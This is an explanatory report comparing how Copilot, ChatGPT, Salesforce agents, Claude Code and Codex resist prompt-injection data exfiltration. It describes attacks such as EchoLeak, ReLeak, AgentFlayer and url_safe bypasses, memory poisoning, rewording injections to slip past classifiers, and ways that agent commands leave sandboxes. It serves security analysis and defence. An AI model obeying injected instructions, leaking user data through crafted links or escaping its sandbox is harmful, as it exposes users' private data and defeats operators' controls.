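Chat products often let the model include an image in an answer by writing a link, and the user's browser then requests the image from the server named in the link. If a hidden instruction makes the model put private data into the link's address, the request sends that data to the server's owner without the user clicking anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. According to *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address it. Microsoft describes the resulting block on images as deterministic and says it took similar steps against "certain untrusted links". In July 2025, Bargury cited Copilot's refusal to display such images as an example of a hard boundary.

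By then another team had already found a gap in it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported an attack called EchoLeak, in which a single email could cause Copilot to leak private data. The victim did not have to open the email, only to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. The attack got past three safeguards, each of which rested on a different assumption:

- An AI classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text. Microsoft had relied on it to recognise hostile instructions, but it missed instructions that seemed to address the human recipient.
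- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing them but missed others that the browser also accepted.
- The browser loaded images only from an allowlist of domains. This assumed that the listed domains would not pass requests on, but one Microsoft service on the list would fetch an outside address when asked.

The classifier was the only soft boundary, since the filter and the allowlist were hard boundaries with incomplete rules. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, adds that a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

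Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Microsoft and Aim made it public in June. Microsoft said that customers had nothing to install and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Aim told Fortune (2025) that the response had taken unusually long. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked kinds of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These options cut the path much earlier than an image filter does, but Copilot then misses any useful information in those messages.

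### The 2025 AgentFlayer results

Bargury's team presented the Einstein attack at Black Hat in August 2025 as part of AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on six products. The table is based on *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a post on Bargury's blog, mbgsec. In a zero-click attack, the victim only uses the product normally.

| Product | What the researchers made it do | Zero-click? | Status or reply, August 2025 |
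|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Find access keys in the user's files and send them out | Yes | Fixed; $1,111 reward |
| Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Reveal a company's customer database | Yes | Fixed; $8,000 reward |
| Cursor with the issue tracker Jira | Collect a developer's credentials and send them out | Yes | Closed; Cursor called it a known issue |
| Salesforce Einstein | Replace customers' contact addresses | Yes | Closed; Salesforce said it was working on a fix |
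| Google Gemini | Give false payment details or a phishing link | No | Closed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Give the user a phishing link | No | Closed |

"Fixed" here means only that the researchers' specific injection had stopped working. In its account of the Copilot Studio attack, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity says Microsoft issued a fix within two months but concludes from tests that the fix was mainly an injection classifier. A classifier is a soft boundary, so a reworded injection might succeed.

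Bargury says that only strict control of data flow has ever stopped his team from achieving a zero-click attack. The Copilot result fits that claim, because the team could make Copilot display a harmful link but needed the user to click it. But EchoLeak, a zero-click attack, had worked on the same product until three months earlier.

### Does market pressure remove hard boundaries?

Bargury's essay gives three examples of hard boundaries that vendors had dropped by July 2025 because of pressure to win users. Previously, Anthropic was reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft removed links written by Copilot, and OpenAI kept Operator, its browsing agent, in a separate experimental interface.

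The OpenAI example is the most convincing. That month OpenAI gave ChatGPT itself an agent with its own browser, which ended the separation. However, a separate interface is weak as a hard boundary because it limits who uses a risky feature but does little to restrict the agent once someone uses it.

Anthropic replaced its complete ban on Claude browsing with a narrower rule. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison describes the page-fetching tool that Anthropic released in September 2025. Claude could fetch an address only if the user had supplied it or it had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages, and software enforced this. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had leaked personal details by getting Claude to follow a series of links on a hostile site. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

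Microsoft's case is harder to judge. Its restriction on links seems to have loosened, but less abruptly than "removed" suggests. The 2024 slides list a ban on links, but in a demonstration during the same talk, Copilot directed a user to a phishing site, so the ban was never complete. In early 2025, the EchoLeak researchers found that Copilot still removed most outside links from its answers. By that summer, Microsoft claimed to block only certain untrusted links, and Bargury's team could still get Copilot to display a phishing link.

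None of this shows why the companies acted, though there is some direct evidence of Salesforce's motive. In an article for Stack Overflow (2025), Salesforce engineers explain that their earlier agents fell short of human performance because they remembered nothing about past interactions. The engineers concluded that the system had to store this context and give it to the models. Einstein's protection depended on keeping some of that context from the model, so the wish for a more capable agent conflicted directly with that protection.

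A later example supports Bargury's argument better than two of the examples in his essay. In July 2025, Microsoft cited as a safeguard that Copilot in Outlook could draft an email but the user had to send it. In May 2026, Willison reported that another Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could include external images that leaked data when the user opened the message.

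Bargury is therefore right that broad bans tend not to last once a vendor wants its agent to do more. But vendors also add hard boundaries, which are usually narrower and usually come after a researcher has demonstrated a leak.

### What the products restrict in late 2026

Copilot still limits where its answers can send requests, but new features have repeatedly created ways to send data out that the limits did not cover. In autumn 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had blocked ordinary images in these pages but not other elements that a browser fetches from outside, such as fonts. He found that the list of permitted sources varied between the Microsoft sites that host Copilot, and concluded that the list was not a reliable security boundary. Microsoft finished fixing the leak in March 2026.

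*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another attack, published by the security firm Varonis in June 2026, as needing a single click. TechDefused explains that Copilot cleaned its answers only after the browser had begun to display them, so a harmful element could load first. Microsoft patched this flaw too.

The most recent findings, published on 3 December 2026, are three zero-click attacks that the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, named ReLeak. Microsoft had patched all three between September and November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how they worked. In one, Bing fetched an image address containing private data, which sent the data to an outside server. The assumption that failed in EchoLeak failed again here, with a different Microsoft service passing on the request. Microsoft had stated in 2025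 that it addresses whole classes of flaw, not just the reported case. In another attack, Copilot created a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software later visited. The third used Copilot's sandbox for running code. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft had documented that this sandbox blocks outgoing traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block.

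All of these repairs concern the end of the path, where data leaves. When Cato tested Copilot in the summer of 2026, an email could still cause it to look up private information and use other tools, as in 2024. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. Copilot's protection at the step where it looks up information and uses tools was therefore still soft. Administrators can set a hard limit at the start of the path by labelling sensitive files and stopping Copilot from summarising them. Rehberger believed in 2026 that Copilot had no equivalent of ChatGPT's check on web addresses.

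Salesforce now builds its agents on Agentforce, and Einstein's restriction does not seem to have fully carried over. In September 2025 the firm Noma Security disclosed an attack called ForcedLeak, in which an Agentforce agent followed instructions in a sales enquiry when an employee asked about it, so the model must have processed the customer's text. Salesforce's allowlist for images included a domain that the company had let expire, and the researchers registered it. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and added Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to unapproved domains. This is a hard boundary on the agent's output, much like Microsoft's.

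In June 2026, Aggarwal announced in *Inside Unified Planner* that all new Agentforce agents run on a rebuilt planner, the component that decides which tools to use. Zenity's findings describe the older Einstein, so customers would have to test again to learn whether the new planner acts on text in retrieved records.

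## ChatGPT: checking web addresses before loading them

Copilot avoids one kind of leak by not displaying outside images. OpenAI let ChatGPT keep displaying them and opening web pages, but added software that checks an address before ChatGPT loads anything from it. For about two years OpenAI did not publish the rule behind this check, and several outsiders tried to work it out. OpenAI gave its own account in January 2026, so we can now compare their guesses with it.

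### How an address carries data

The image links leaked data from Copilot because a server receives the whole address of each request, including any private text that an injected instruction made the model add. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a page can leak data the same way. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log.

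With ChatGPT, such a request can come from the user's browser or app, which fetches images linked in the model's answer, or from OpenAI's servers, which fetch pages the model opens while working on the answer. A check that runs in the app can stop only the app's own requests.

### A new request in the traffic

Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI in April 2023. It still worked that December, when he demonstrated it live on a volunteer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the next morning he found ChatGPT's web page sending each image's address to a function on OpenAI's servers, url_safe, before displaying the image. When he tried an image URL with an email address added to it, the function returned "safe: false" and the browser never requested the image.

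He could see this exchange because the client made the request. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat with a list of permitted image sources that the website sends to the browser, where anyone can read it. OpenAI's traffic showed each address and the verdict on it, but not the reason for the verdict. Willison (2023) found it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked all outside images, and expected inventive attackers to get around the check.

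Pass-or-fail results alone can provide some information about how the check works. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own website that differed by a single character, and nine of them passed. A rule that judged whole websites would have treated all 36 alike. He guessed that ChatGPT might check the index of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to see whether an image already existed. He also hoped that OpenAI had not left the decision to a language model alone.

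### What outsiders inferred

The security firm Imperva tested url_safe directly by sending it chosen addresses and reading the replies, as described in its *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, written when ChatGPT's memory feature was new. This is a cleaner test than asking ChatGPT to display an image, because the model may refuse to write the link.

Imperva concluded that the function approved an address if it appeared in the text of the conversation, which included the standing instructions that users can save in their settings. An attack would normally fail, because the model has to combine the attacker's address with the user's data, and the resulting address appears nowhere in the conversation. The function approved any string from the conversation, even if it was not a valid address. That looks like an ordinary text search that doesn't rely on a model's interpretation, so the check was a hard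 boundary.

The rule had exceptions. An address with nothing after the domain name passed even if nobody had mentioned it. Some well-known domains passed with any subdomain (the part before the domain name), and OpenAI's own domain passed with any added text.

Bargury described a narrower rule in July 2025. According to Zenity Labs, the user must have explicitly supplied the address. His rule differs from Imperva's when an address appears only in a web page or email that the agent has processed. An attacker may have written that page or email. Imperva's post supports either reading, because it refers to the whole conversation in some places and to the user's own content in another.

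In September 2025, the security firm Radware found that ChatGPT would open addresses contained in an email, but only exactly as they appeared there (*ZombieAgent*). It would not open addresses that an attacker had planted in its memory. This suggests that a stranger's email was an acceptable source of addresses for opening pages, though the rule may have been stricter for images, which Bargury was writing about.

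Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) lists several factors that seemed to affect whether an address passed the check, including trust in the domain, the presence of a subdomain or added parameters, and the content of the conversation. These broadly match Imperva's rule and its exceptions. Tenable adds that the check also covered ordinary links, and that ChatGPT omitted any that failed from its answer.

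The exceptions for trusted domains were the weak point. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that links on Bing's domain always passed, although some of them forward the visitor to other sites. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger describes finding two approved domains where an outsider could read the logs of incoming requests. OpenAI had treated trusted domains as safe destinations, but outsiders could receive data through them. Copilot's list of permitted image sources had failed because of a similar assumption. Rehberger reported his findings in October 2024 and Tenable reported its own that December, but neither knew of a fix when they published in 2025.

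### The rule OpenAI published

OpenAI's 2026 account describes the same weakness in relying on a list of trusted websites, since many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere. It adds that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address is already public.

ChatGPT uses a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for an exact match in the crawler's index. If there is one, the agent can load the page or image. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation and lets them decide whether to load it.

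The rule works because an address that the model has just assembled from someone's private data is almost certainly new. An address that the crawler recorded independently of the user is much less likely to contain that user's secrets. OpenAI says "much less likely" because people sometimes publish addresses containing private information.

An index also means the software doesn't have to recognise private data. This is useful because a simpler guard that searches for private data can miss it when it is disguised. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a test agent an invented secret and had a guard search its outgoing requests for it. They then used injected text to make the model disguise the secret before sending it. Across their set of attacks, 56.7% of attempts leaked the secret without the guard and 50.0% with it. An improved guard that could undo the expected disguises stopped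 all of those attempts, but it missed one unfamiliar disguise every time. OpenAI's index avoids this problem because an address containing private data is equally new whether the data is disguised or in plain text.

Rehberger had therefore guessed the right kind of mechanism but the wrong index. He acknowledges this in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, which discusses a longer technical paper released alongside OpenAI's account. As he understands it, an address that the user types into a chat also counts as safe for the rest of that chat. If so, part of the rule that Bargury and Imperva described still applies as an exception to the newer rule.

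### Did the rule change?

A web index alone does not easily explain Imperva's results, because url_safe approved arbitrary fragments of a user's conversation, which an index would not contain. At least part of the check must have searched the conversation at that time. OpenAI could also have been using an index, since Imperva reports no test of a specific public page that the conversation had not mentioned.

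ChatGPT's address checks seem to have changed in the second half of 2025. In 2025, Rehberger noticed that url_safe no longer appeared in the client's traffic, and he later dated new protections to around August. But Radware's attack, reported on 26 September, used addresses the attacker had prepared. An index would probably have rejected them, so the index may not yet have covered the tool that opens pages. On 16 December, OpenAI fixed the flaw Radware had exploited, six weeks before it published the index rule.

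ChatGPT most likely searched the conversation and made exceptions for trusted domains until mid-2025, then adopted the index in stages, though OpenAI's announcement gives no dates for the change. If so, Rehberger's 2023 guess may have been wrong when he made it and become nearly right later. The nine images that passed his first test do not settle the matter, because a crawler might have found only some of them, or his prompt might have spelled out some of the addresses in full.

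### Four addresses that separate the hypotheses

A tester could distinguish these rules with four harmless addresses on websites they control. The table shows the verdict expected under each rule, ignoring the exceptions for trusted domains.

| Test address | Imperva: in the conversation | Bargury: supplied by the user | Rehberger in 2023: in Bing's index | OpenAI in 2026: in its own index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
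| Unpublished, but typed by the user | Pass | Pass | Fail | No match, but probably allowed |
| Public, but not mentioned in the chat | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Never published or mentioned | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Public, with new text added | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two addresses most resemble a real attack and would fail under every hypothesis, so a tester who tried only those would learn that the check worked but not how. The typed address and the unmentioned public page are harmless, and testing them helps show whether the product looks for an address in the conversation or in an index. If both pass, the product probably uses an index but makes an exception for addresses the user typed, as Rehberger believes.

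The tester can't use any of the four to distinguish Imperva's account from Bargury's. That requires an unpublished address that appears only in a document the agent reads. To distinguish Bing's index from OpenAI's, the tester needs a page that only one of the two crawlers has visited. A site owner could arrange this because crawlers usually identify themselves to the server, and Tenable noticed that OpenAI's search crawler does. The test would work only if the same crawler supplied the index used for safety checks.

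In 2024, a tester could have submitted all four addresses to url_safe and read the verdicts. The client no longer exposes the function, so the tester has to get the model to request each address, which is awkward when the address must not appear in the chat. If the tester's server receives nothing, the check may have blocked the request, or the model may never have made it.

Rahman and Kim ran into a similar problem when they tested the ChatGPT product. They used web pages with hidden instructions that had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model reveal an invented secret in up to 100% of attempts when the researchers called it directly. ChatGPT did not reveal the secret in any of 48 valid attempts, though the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4% at 95% confidence. The researchers could not tell what had stopped the attacks. The product might have used a different model, stricter instructions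 or a filter on incoming pages.

The address check may not have affected the results, because the test measured whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply and did not require the agent to load an address. With one of the test pages, ChatGPT said it would not disclose the secret, so a soft boundary probably stopped at least some of the attempts.

### What the check protects

OpenAI limits its guarantee to one kind of leak: the check is meant to stop an agent from quietly revealing a user's data through the address of something it loads. It does not establish that a page is truthful or free of injected instructions. A user can also approve an unverified address after seeing the warning, and the protection then depends on the user's judgement, as it does with ChatGPT's other approval prompts. Small leaks remain possible because an agent's choice among approved addresses can convey information.

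For a long time the protection also depended on which app a person used. Each client had to call url_safe before displaying an image, so OpenAI needed to add the check to every client separately. In December 2023 only the web version had it, and the iPhone app did not. The Mac and Android apps launched without it in 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Rehberger had suggested making the check on the server, which would have protected all the apps at once. He suspected that OpenAI had put it in the client so that answers could appear as the model produced them.

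ChatGPT's memory feature made the omission more serious. Rehberger showed in June 2024 that a hostile web page could plant an instruction in a user's memories that made the Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, even in later chats. OpenAI fixed the leak in that app in September 2024, but web pages could still plant memories. OpenAI had closed an earlier report about planted memories because it considered them a model safety issue, not a security concern.

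Tenable found another restriction that was supposed to keep hostile pages away from private data. ChatGPT seemed to open pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, that had no access to the user's memories. In one demonstration, the user's memories included a request for emojis in replies, but SearchGPT's reply contained none. Even if SearchGPT followed a hostile page's instructions, it had nothing private to reveal. But its output became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT, which did have the memories, could follow instructions in that output on the next turn. Salesforce Einstein's protection had failed in the same way. Once ChatGPT was following the attacker's instructions, the address check was the main obstacle to getting the data out.

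By March 2026, other OpenAI products also used the check, under the name Safe Url. OpenAI says it covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles long reports. Small programs that run inside ChatGPT are similarly protected by a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Rehberger still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may build a new feature without it.

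Safe Url is part of OpenAI's broader aim, set out in the same article, to limit the harm when someone succeeds in manipulating an agent. OpenAI says the model's safety training leads it to refuse in most of the attacks OpenAI knows of. Safe Url handles the cases in which the model is persuaded, by either blocking the transmission or showing the user what would be sent and asking for confirmation.

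OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for companies published in August 2026, applies this reasoning to agents in general. It calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm an agent could still do with all enforced controls in place. For example, an agent might read sensitive customer records and draft a reply that an employee must approve before it is sent. The approval limits what the agent can send by that route, but the agent has already read the records and may have another permitted way to disclose them.

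### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter optional setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who need more protection than the address check gives them. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for OpenAI's enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

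The setting disables or restricts functions that could send data out. Like Microsoft, OpenAI calls such limits deterministic. The table is based on OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Search, though results may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web | Upload images and generate new ones |
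| Deep Research | Off | Use ordinary chat |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser | Off | Use ordinary chat |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access, even with the user's approval | Write and edit the code |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Upload files by hand |

Lockdown Mode restricts browsing more than Safe Url does. With Safe Url, an agent that loads an approved address still contacts the website's server. In Lockdown Mode, the agent gets the page from OpenAI's stored copy, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The website's owner therefore can't see which page the agent chose or learn anything from that choice. However, ChatGPT can't reliably look up today's news or a price that has just changed in this mode.

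Connected apps, such as email or file storage, are harder to restrict because many people need them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change data in them where these conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, it does not switch off every app automatically, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that write data anywhere an attacker might see it. Allowing such an action could let data leak despite Lockdown Mode's other restrictions.

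Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or turn off ChatGPT's memory. Users who control the setting themselves can switch it off for a single chat, so a persuasive message could still lead someone to remove the protection. Lockdown Mode also does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, even if it could not send the file's contents to anyone.

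Willison (2026) welcomed the design because it enforces limits with ordinary software, which attackers cannot override with prompts. He argues that data theft by prompt injection requires private data, hostile content and a way to send data out, and that removing the last usually reduces an agent's usefulness least. But he concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker, since otherwise OpenAI would have had little reason to build the mode. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, presented the mode as a worthwhile trade-off for people at higher risk.

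OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of functions or newly discovered techniques. In November, *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) described a finding by the security firm Check Point that data could leak through a feature missing from Lockdown Mode's list of restrictions.

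## Claude Code and Codex: operating-system limits on coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work on the programmer's computer, whereas ChatGPT opens web pages from OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can check each address first. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands with the programmer's access to files and accounts, and one command can start many other programs. A rule about a command's text can't cover everything those programs will do, but the operating system can block an action when a program attempts it. Codex enforces these operating-system limits by default, while Claude Code does so only if the user turns on its sandbox.

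### How analysts could read the code

Codex's command-line program is open source, so outsiders can read the exact rules it gives the operating system. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026) examines these rules in a version from February 2026. Anthropic publishes the component that builds Claude Code's sandbox but not the rest of the product. *Harness Engineering*, the comparison of eleven coding agents, still analyzes Claude Code's source, using a copy that had circulated since the code was exposed in March 2026. It compares this March version with a July release of Codex and warns that the Claude Code on sale in July may differ.

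For later versions of Claude Code, the main evidence is Anthropic's documentation. Soldani (2026) checked the statements about the product in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against that documentation as it stood on 12 November 2026, which establishes what Anthropic promises. He tested only a few points on a running copy.

Published findings about an agent can be wrong or go out of date even when its code is open. The April 2026 edition of *Harness Engineering* printed Codex's command rules in the wrong configuration language, an error the July edition corrects. Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex on Linux controlled access to files with a mechanism called Landlock. Eight months later, Codex used a program called bubblewrap for this and kept Landlock only as a fallback.

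A tester can also try the sandboxes directly. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program inside Codex's sandbox without involving the model, so if an action is blocked, the model can't be what blocked it. Claude Code's sandbox is slightly harder to test because commands that users type usually run outside it. Anthropic therefore suggests asking Claude to run a few harmless commands, such as one that creates an empty file in the home folder.

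### What the operating system can refuse

Codex and Claude Code use operating-system mechanisms that determine which of a program's system calls can succeed. The restrictions also apply to any program that the confined command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

On macOS, Seatbelt restricts a program to the operations its profile permits. Codex's profile denies everything by default, with exceptions such as starting other programs and writing inside the project folder. Seatbelt can block writes to a particular file. It can also block all network connections except those to a chosen port on the same computer, which lets a vendor force all traffic through a proxy.

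On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap to run commands in an environment where the whole filesystem is read-only except for the project folder. Bubblewrap can also put a command in a separate network environment with no route to the outside. These limits are part of the environment the command runs in, so Bubblewrap doesn't check requests one by one.

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up access to files outside chosen folders. The program can't get that access back. Landlock can block writes to the home folder while allowing writes to the project folder.

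Seccomp, another part of the Linux kernel, filters system calls by type. It can refuse every attempt to open a network connection, but it can't allow writes to one folder and refuse them to another, because it can't read file names. Codex therefore combines it with bubblewrap. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same computer. Without that filter, a command with no network access might still use a Unix socket to get a program with more permissions to act for it.

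### One command through both products

Suppose a project's set-up instructions tell the agent to download a settings file from a website and save it in the user's home folder. The command to do this contacts the network and writes outside the project, and the user has written no rule about it.

Codex first compares the command with its rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require approval. No rule matches this command, so Codex works inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that network access is off by default and that commands can write only to the project and temporary folders. The model may recognise that the command needs more access and request approval in advance. If it doesn't, Codex starts the command, and the download fails because there is no network access. A write to the home folder would fail too. Codex's software then checks whether the sandbox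 probably caused the failure, and Codex can ask the user to allow the command more access. The model's judgement affects when Codex asks the user, but the command fails without approval in either case.

Claude Code also begins with rules. It checks for a rule that denies the command, then for one that requires asking the user, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broader denial. If the sandbox is on and no rule matches, Claude Code normally runs the command without asking, because the sandbox confines it. Any network request from the command goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the website's name against a list of allowed sites that is empty at first. In manual mode, if the site isn't listed, the command waits while the user decides whether to allow it. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews actions instead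 of the user, so Claude names the websites the command needs and the classifier judges them together with the command.

Approval lets the command reach the website but not write to the home folder. The download succeeds, but the operating system blocks the command from saving the file. Claude may then try to run the whole command again outside the sandbox.

With the sandbox off, the operating system treats Claude's commands the same as the user's own. Soldani reports that new sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions such as organisations with a special configuration for health data. In a default session, the classifier is therefore the main obstacle to this command.

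| Stage | Codex, default settings | Claude Code, sandbox on | Claude Code, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | May allow, question or forbid the command | May deny, question or allow it | Same |
| Review before it starts | None, unless the model asks to leave the sandbox | Classifier in auto mode, because the command needs a new website | Classifier |
| Download | Fails, no network | Works only if someone or something approves the website | Works if the classifier permits the command |
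| Save to the home folder | System refuses | System refuses | Works if the classifier permits the command |
| After a refusal | Codex can ask to go beyond the sandbox | Claude can try again outside the sandbox | The command has not run |

The sandbox also saves users time because confined commands can run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts after it introduced the sandbox. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops, but people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully, which would help security.

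### Who can lift the sandbox

Claude Code and Codex both sandbox the commands they run but leave the agent's main program outside the sandbox. Some program has to be outside to set up the sandbox, but this one can also run commands without it. Anthropic's engineers regard this as a weakness of Claude Code, because a persuasive injected instruction or a user's careless click can lead the main program to run a command unsandboxed. They contrast it with the first version of Claude Cowork, which ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine and left no program outside that could grant exceptions.

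In Claude Code, the permission mode determines whether a second attempt can run outside the sandbox. The user decides in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. Another mode refuses all such attempts, and a fourth permits them all. If the user has already written a rule allowing a certain download tool, that tool can also run outside the sandbox without a further prompt, even though the user may have meant to allow it only inside.

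The sandbox is a hard boundary while it is in force, because the operating system blocks forbidden writes however the model behaves. But a classifier, which is a soft boundary, may be able to remove the sandbox. Users can close this gap with a strict setting that makes Claude Code ignore requests to leave the sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs commands unconfined if the sandbox isn't available, so users also need a second setting that stops it from starting in that case. Even in strict mode, any command the user has excluded from the sandbox runs with the user's full access.

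Codex users can remove the exception by telling it never to ask for approval while leaving the sandbox on. Codex then has to work within the limits or fail. Companies can also impose limits centrally. OpenAI requires its staff to keep Codex in the sandbox and manages a list of destinations that Codex may contact. Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar ones.

| Default | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
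| Sandbox | On | Off |
| Where confined commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Same |
| What confined commands can read | Most of the computer | Most of the computer, including credential files |
| Network for confined commands | Off | No websites approved at first |
| Windows without a Linux layer | Has its own sandbox | No sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, the instructions a person might type in a terminal. Claude's tools for reading and editing files, its web tools and its connectors to other services run outside the sandbox. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it unless a permission rule also forbids that. Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code inside a container or the sandbox component that Anthropic publishes.

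The network limits also have gaps. When a Codex user turns on network access for commands, the commands can reach the whole internet unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that restricts destinations. Claude Code always uses a proxy when its network restrictions are on, but the proxy relies on the website name that the program supplies and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic. A program could therefore, in some cases, give the name of an approved site and connect to a different one. Anthropic's documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

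### Rules, classifier and user

In the March source, *Harness Engineering* found three layers of permission in Claude Code: fixed rules, then an AI classifier, then a question to the user. The optional sandbox is a further backstop. Background helper agents can't ask the user questions, so they have only the first two layers, and Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed a question. It also counts refusals and goes back to asking the user after a certain number.

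These layers protect against different things. The harness enforces the fixed rules regardless of what the model tries to do, but it applies them only to the text of a command. Anthropic points out that the sandbox still restricts a permitted command that does more than its name suggests. The classifier can take a command's purpose into account, but it is a soft boundary. The last layer depends on the user paying attention.

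Soldani describes "mods", a kind of plug-in that runs code inside Claude Code. On a personal computer that no company manages, an installed mod can approve an action even when a fixed rule denies it, so a user who relies on the rule is also relying on the author of every installed mod.

Codex has moved towards Claude Code's design. In April 2026, *Harness Engineering* listed Codex's lack of an AI classifier as a difference between the two. By July, Codex had an optional model to review requests that would otherwise go to the user. If the reviewer takes too long or gives an answer that the software can't read, the action does not run. Codex had also adopted almost the same names as Claude Code for its hooks, the points where users can insert their own checks.

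The two products still differ most in their sandboxes. *Harness Engineering* calls Codex's sandbox the most serious investment in sandboxing among the eleven agents. Five of the others have no built-in sandbox. In April, the researchers wondered whether only very large projects build one, but they then added Hermes, which has about 642,000 lines of code and no operating-system sandbox of its own. Hermes can run commands in containers or on other machines, and its developers concentrated on detecting hostile content.

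The developers of Pi, another of the eleven, deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code carries this risk, since a user could easily assume that its sandbox also covers the file tools. But a limit on shell commands still stops a great deal, so the argument supports clear labelling more than having no sandbox.

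### How strong different kinds of sandbox are

A command might also escape by exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined this risk in five products that developers use to run AI-written code. It did not test the sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex, but the five products are a useful comparison for them.

The products e2b, microsandbox and arrakis run code in small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host, as it did in claude.ai. Daytona uses ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel. Seatbelt and bubblewrap also run commands on the host's kernel, so in this respect the coding agents' sandboxes are most like Daytona's.

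The researchers made six kinds of measurement:

- how much of the host's kernel the confined code could reach, directly or through the sandbox software
- how many facts about the host it could read
- whether an operator could add further protections
- the record of published flaws
- how quickly each product adopted fixes
- how thoroughly developers tested the underlying software with automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing

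The table gives three of the results. The third column shows how many features the confined code could reach, out of 14 associated with past attacks on the kernel. Reaching a feature doesn't mean an attack on it would succeed.

| Product | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Updates to the isolating software, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | 0 | 7 | Default unchanged for 399 days when customers host it themselves |
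| microsandbox | 0 | 11 | Every one to three months |
| arrakis | 1 | 12 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| gVisor | 2 | 5 | Current |
| Daytona | 10 | 11 | Current |

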